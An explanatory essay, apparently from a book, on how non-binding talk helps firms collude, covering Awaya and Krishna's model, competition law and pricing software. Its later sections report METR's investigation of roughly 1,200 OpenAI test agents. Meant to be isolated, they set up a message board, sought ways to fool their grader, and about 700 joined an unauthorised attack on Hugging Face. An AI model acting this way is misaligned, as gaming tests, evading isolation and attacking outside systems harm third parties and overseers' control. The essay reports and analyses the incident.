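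Firms that negotiate prices privately with each customer can't easily see whether a rival is cheating, a problem George Stigler described in 1964. When such a firm's sales fall, the cause may be a rival's secret discount or just a bad month.

*On Tacit versus Explicit Collusion* (Awaya and Krishna, 2014), published in 2016 as *On Communication and Collusion*, shows how talk can help firms collude. In the model, each firm sees its own sales but not its rivals' sales or prices. The firms can tell each other what they sold, but nobody can check the reports. Under certain conditions, these reports let firms earn nearly as much as a monopolist, while without them profits in every equilibrium fall well short of that.

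Unverifiable reports can expose a firm that secretly cuts its price, because its lie has to fit what its rival reports to avoid suspicion. The model assumes that firms' sales are more closely correlated when they charge similar prices. An honest firm that had a good month can therefore expect that its rival did too. A firm that has secretly cut its price knows less about its rival's month, so it doesn't know which lie would fit.

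A simplified version with two firms shows how this works. Each firm earns 7 a month if both keep to the agreed price and 6 if they compete. A firm that secretly undercuts the other earns 8 for that month. Each firm's sales turn out either high or low, and after seeing its own, it reports "high" or "low" at the same moment as the other. Matching reports mean that the agreement continues, while conflicting reports start a price war. Suppose the chances are as follows:

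| | Both charge the agreed price | One firm secretly undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| The honest firm's sales are low | 50% | 55% |
| The two reports conflict | 5% | 45% |

When both firms are honest, their sales match 95% of the time, and so do their reports. Suppose that after one firm undercuts, it cannot infer the other's sales from its own. Its best choice is always to report "low", because the honest firm's sales are now slightly more likely to be low than high. The honest firm still reports "high" 45% of the time, and the reports then conflict.

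Without reports, an honest firm might start a price war whenever its own sales are low. Undercutting would then raise the chance of a war by only 5 percentage points. To deter a firm from undercutting for an extra point, the war would have to cost it at least 20 points, because 5% of 20 is 1. But honest firms have low sales half the time, so the wars would cost them an average of 10 points a month to protect a gain of 1 point, and they would do better to compete.

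With reports, undercutting raises the chance of a war from 5% to 45%. A war that costs 2.5 points is enough to deter it, because the extra 40% chance of war adds an expected loss of 1 point (40% of 2.5). Honest firms set off a war only 5% of the time, which costs them an average of 0.125 points a month, so they keep most of the gain from collusion.

This arithmetic doesn't prove that silent firms can't collude, because they might use better strategies, such as looking at several months of sales together. The theorem covers those strategies too, but it holds the discount factor fixed and depends on how sales vary. If a price cut had a large and obvious effect on a rival's sales, for example, the firms would have less need to talk.

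An honest firm also has good reason to report its sales truthfully. If its sales were high, its rival's probably were too, so reporting "high" gives it the best chance of avoiding a price war. The report is useful even though it contains no proposal or promise. Sugar refiners' explanations helped rivals interpret what they saw, whereas these reports let firms compare information that each sees separately.

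However, the firms have to start a price war when their reports conflict, even though neither thinks the other has cheated. When everyone follows the plan, reports conflict only by chance, so both firms would prefer to ignore the conflict. If they can talk again and agree to ignore it, the threat disappears, as it did when Susan proposed on Monday evening that she and Roberto start afresh.

### How competition law treats non-binding talk

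A court that won't enforce a cartel's agreement may still punish the firms for making it. Under American law, price-fixing requires an agreement, but the agreement need not be binding or even successful. European law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without reaching a full agreement, and exchanging information about future prices can be enough. Cartel talk therefore isn't strictly cheap talk, because each meeting carries a risk of fines or prison. This risk doesn't obviously make the firms' messages more credible, since a firm that plans to cheat faces the same risk.

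Even an unsuccessful proposal can be illegal. In 1982, the president of American Airlines telephoned the president of Braniff, a competitor, and proposed that Braniff raise its fares by 20%, saying he would raise American's the next morning. Braniff would have had to act first and trust him to follow. Its president recorded the call and gave the tape to the government. In 1984, an appeals court held that the proposal could count as attempted monopolisation even though Braniff never accepted it.

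By contrast, American law generally allows firms to keep prices high if each does so independently. The distinction is less clear in economics, because a high price can be an equilibrium of the same repeated game whether or not the firms have communicated. Kaplow (2024) quotes the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, who thought that courts shouldn't require proof of explicit collusion if economic evidence shows that firms are colluding. Posner considered whether a scheme leaves evidence of actual communication "a detail" from an economic standpoint.

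Awaya and Krishna's result suggests that talk sometimes matters, because it can allow firms to earn profits they couldn't reach in silence. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013) take a similar view and give examples of markets where tacit coordination is enough to raise profits and others where firms would need to communicate. In a later paper, Awaya and Krishna note that many countries restrict talk among firms on the premise that this limits collusion, but that the link between talk and collusion is surprisingly hard to establish formally.

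If sales reports help firms catch cheats, regulators could make the reports less frequent instead of banning them. Penn State's *Collaborative research communication cartels and collusion*, a description of the wider project, suggests limiting firms to yearly exchanges of sales figures rather than quarterly ones. A cheat would then have longer to profit before the others could compare figures. The US Supreme Court took a different approach to the sugar refiners in 1936, objecting mainly to the steps they took to make each other stick to announced prices rather than to the announcements.

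Recent rules on pricing software mostly extend this law to a new kind of intermediary. Since January 2026, California has expressly prohibited firms from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which still requires an agreement. A New York law that took effect in December 2025 goes further, treating landlords as having made an illegal agreement if they knowingly or recklessly set rents using software that coordinates prices among them, even if they never speak to each other. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents. It would bar the company from training its models on private data less than a year old, which is close to the limit that the Penn State project suggests. None of these measures clearly covers separate algorithms that learn to keep prices high by watching each other's public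 prices.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

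Many of the agents had unintentionally been given tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. They were looking for a general way to make the automatic grader accept a false solution, and for information in Hugging Face's systems about how the grader worked. METR counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas and about 19,000 that asked questions or made requests. Around 3,800 dealt directly with coordination, such as who should do what.

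One agent inherited another's notes and began assigning work to the rest. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it, sometimes through several intermediaries. It had no authority over the other agents and no way to pay or punish them, but they often accepted the work and passed parts of it on.

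The agents also invented conventions for sharing tools and files. An agent could claim ownership of something, ask others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, several agents had agreed that only one would write to a shared store. When that agent stopped responding, another had to choose between leaving the work undone and breaking the rule. It announced a countdown, received no objection and took over. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second and agreed to let it remain the only writer. The two agents had the same goal and needed only to avoid acting at the same time, so an announcement was enough.

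But the conventions often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes before going ahead with a risky plan, and others ignored requests to wait. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. A valid signature shows who sent a message, but not whether the message is true. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

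The attack grew quickly once one agent had shown that part of it worked and another had reproduced the result. Of the 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand, over 90% joined. Not all of this was due to cheap talk, because other agents can test a working method, as they could the cheats that spread through the DeepMind researchers' swarm, but they cannot test a promise to hunt stag.

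Talk could also restrain the agents. One considered emailing the owner of a private dataset, worried that this would be manipulative, and asked the others to consent to the email or veto it. METR reports that ethical objections stopped the agents from pursuing the idea. Such restraint was unusual. Many agents recognised that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them.

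### Did the agents want different things?

When Susan tells Roberto which restaurant she is going to, he can believe her because neither gains by misleading the other. If the agents in the incident also had nothing to gain by misleading each other, we can learn little from their cooperation about whether talk works between agents whose interests conflict.

The agents' interests mostly coincided. A general way to fool the grader would have helped every agent with an impossible task, and one agent's success took nothing from the others. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of the same internal OpenAI model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found only a few explicit trades and didn't notice agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, METR judged that 97 wanted information about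 the grader or access to it, and that 21 wanted to help or empower other agents or return a favour.

Still, the agents' payoffs conflicted somewhat. Each agent had a limited budget, so time spent on the group's projects left less for its own task, as in a public goods game. The agents contributed freely anyway, so they probably cared about more than their own scores. One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain this, but METR did not investigate it.

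The clearest conflicts were over experiments that would likely make an agent fail its own task but give the others useful information. One agent promised to run such an experiment, then tried to delay it by two hours. Another urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the first agent had little chance of passing anyway and that the results could save hundreds. The first agent wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget, but that fairness favoured going ahead. It apparently decided to keep its promise, though METR couldn't confirm that it did.

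The agent may have given up little by doing this, though it looks like a person keeping a promise against her own interest. Suppose an agent thinks it has a 5% chance of passing, and that running its experiment would forfeit that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It would lose 0.05 expected passes, and the others would gain 3 in total. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at more than one-sixtieth of its own. In a large group of similar agents, a little concern for the others can therefore outweigh a real conflict of interest.

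Other agents put their own tasks first. One proposed a type of experiment that others then ran at their own risk. It prepared to run a version itself, but cancelled shortly before its deadline because it thought the risk to its score was too high. An agent that wanted to exploit the group could have done the same on purpose, but METR reports no sign that this one did.

The incident is therefore good evidence that agents with largely shared goals can use non-binding messages to organise quickly and on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that such messages can sustain cooperation in a dilemma. Firms in a cartel have a sharper conflict, because a firm that undercuts the others takes customers from them.

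### Cases that nobody recorded

Most of what we know about cartels comes from those that were caught, and these may be unusual. A cartel that keeps detailed minutes is easier to convict, and a member who quarrels with the others is more likely to go to the authorities. Peter Bryant and E. Woodrow Eckard estimated in 1991 that American authorities had at most a 13% to 17% chance of catching a price-fixing cartel in a given year. They could base this estimate only on cartels that were eventually caught.

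American law generally requires evidence of an agreement, so the members of nearly every convicted cartel talked to each other. Conviction records can't show that talk is necessary for collusion, because firms that collude silently rarely appear in them. They also can't show how often talk fails, since a proposal that goes nowhere may leave no trace. We know about the call to Braniff only because Braniff's president recorded it.

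Denmark unintentionally provided something close to a comparison of the same firms with and without a communication channel. In 1993, its competition authority began publishing the actual prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to encourage competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard (1997) found that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They considered other explanations, such as a business upturn, but thought it more likely that publishing the prices had softened competition. The case supports the idea that better monitoring raises prices, but it doesn't show that cheap talk would do the same, because the authority's figures were verified.

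No such comparison exists for the OpenAI agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, but METR's analysis covers only those that used the board. METR believes they reached some milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. That is plausible, particularly for experiments in which one agent failed so that others could learn, but nobody ran the same agents without the board. Agents also spread mistakes through the board. Those on it spent days trying to get around a check they thought the grader would make, when OpenAI hadn't used one.

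OpenAI chose the dates and questions the investigation covered and could remove non-public information, although METR says all important redactions were marked. METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read the records, and often found the agents unreliable. The same model had taken part in the incident, so METR couldn't rule out that it gave a misleading account.

Incidents are also more likely to be reported when they are easy to notice and do a lot of damage. These agents left tens of thousands of messages and broke into another company, which disclosed the attack. A few agents that quietly agreed to approve each other's work would be much harder to notice. So we can't infer from this incident how often deployed agents coordinate through messages, or how often they try and fail.
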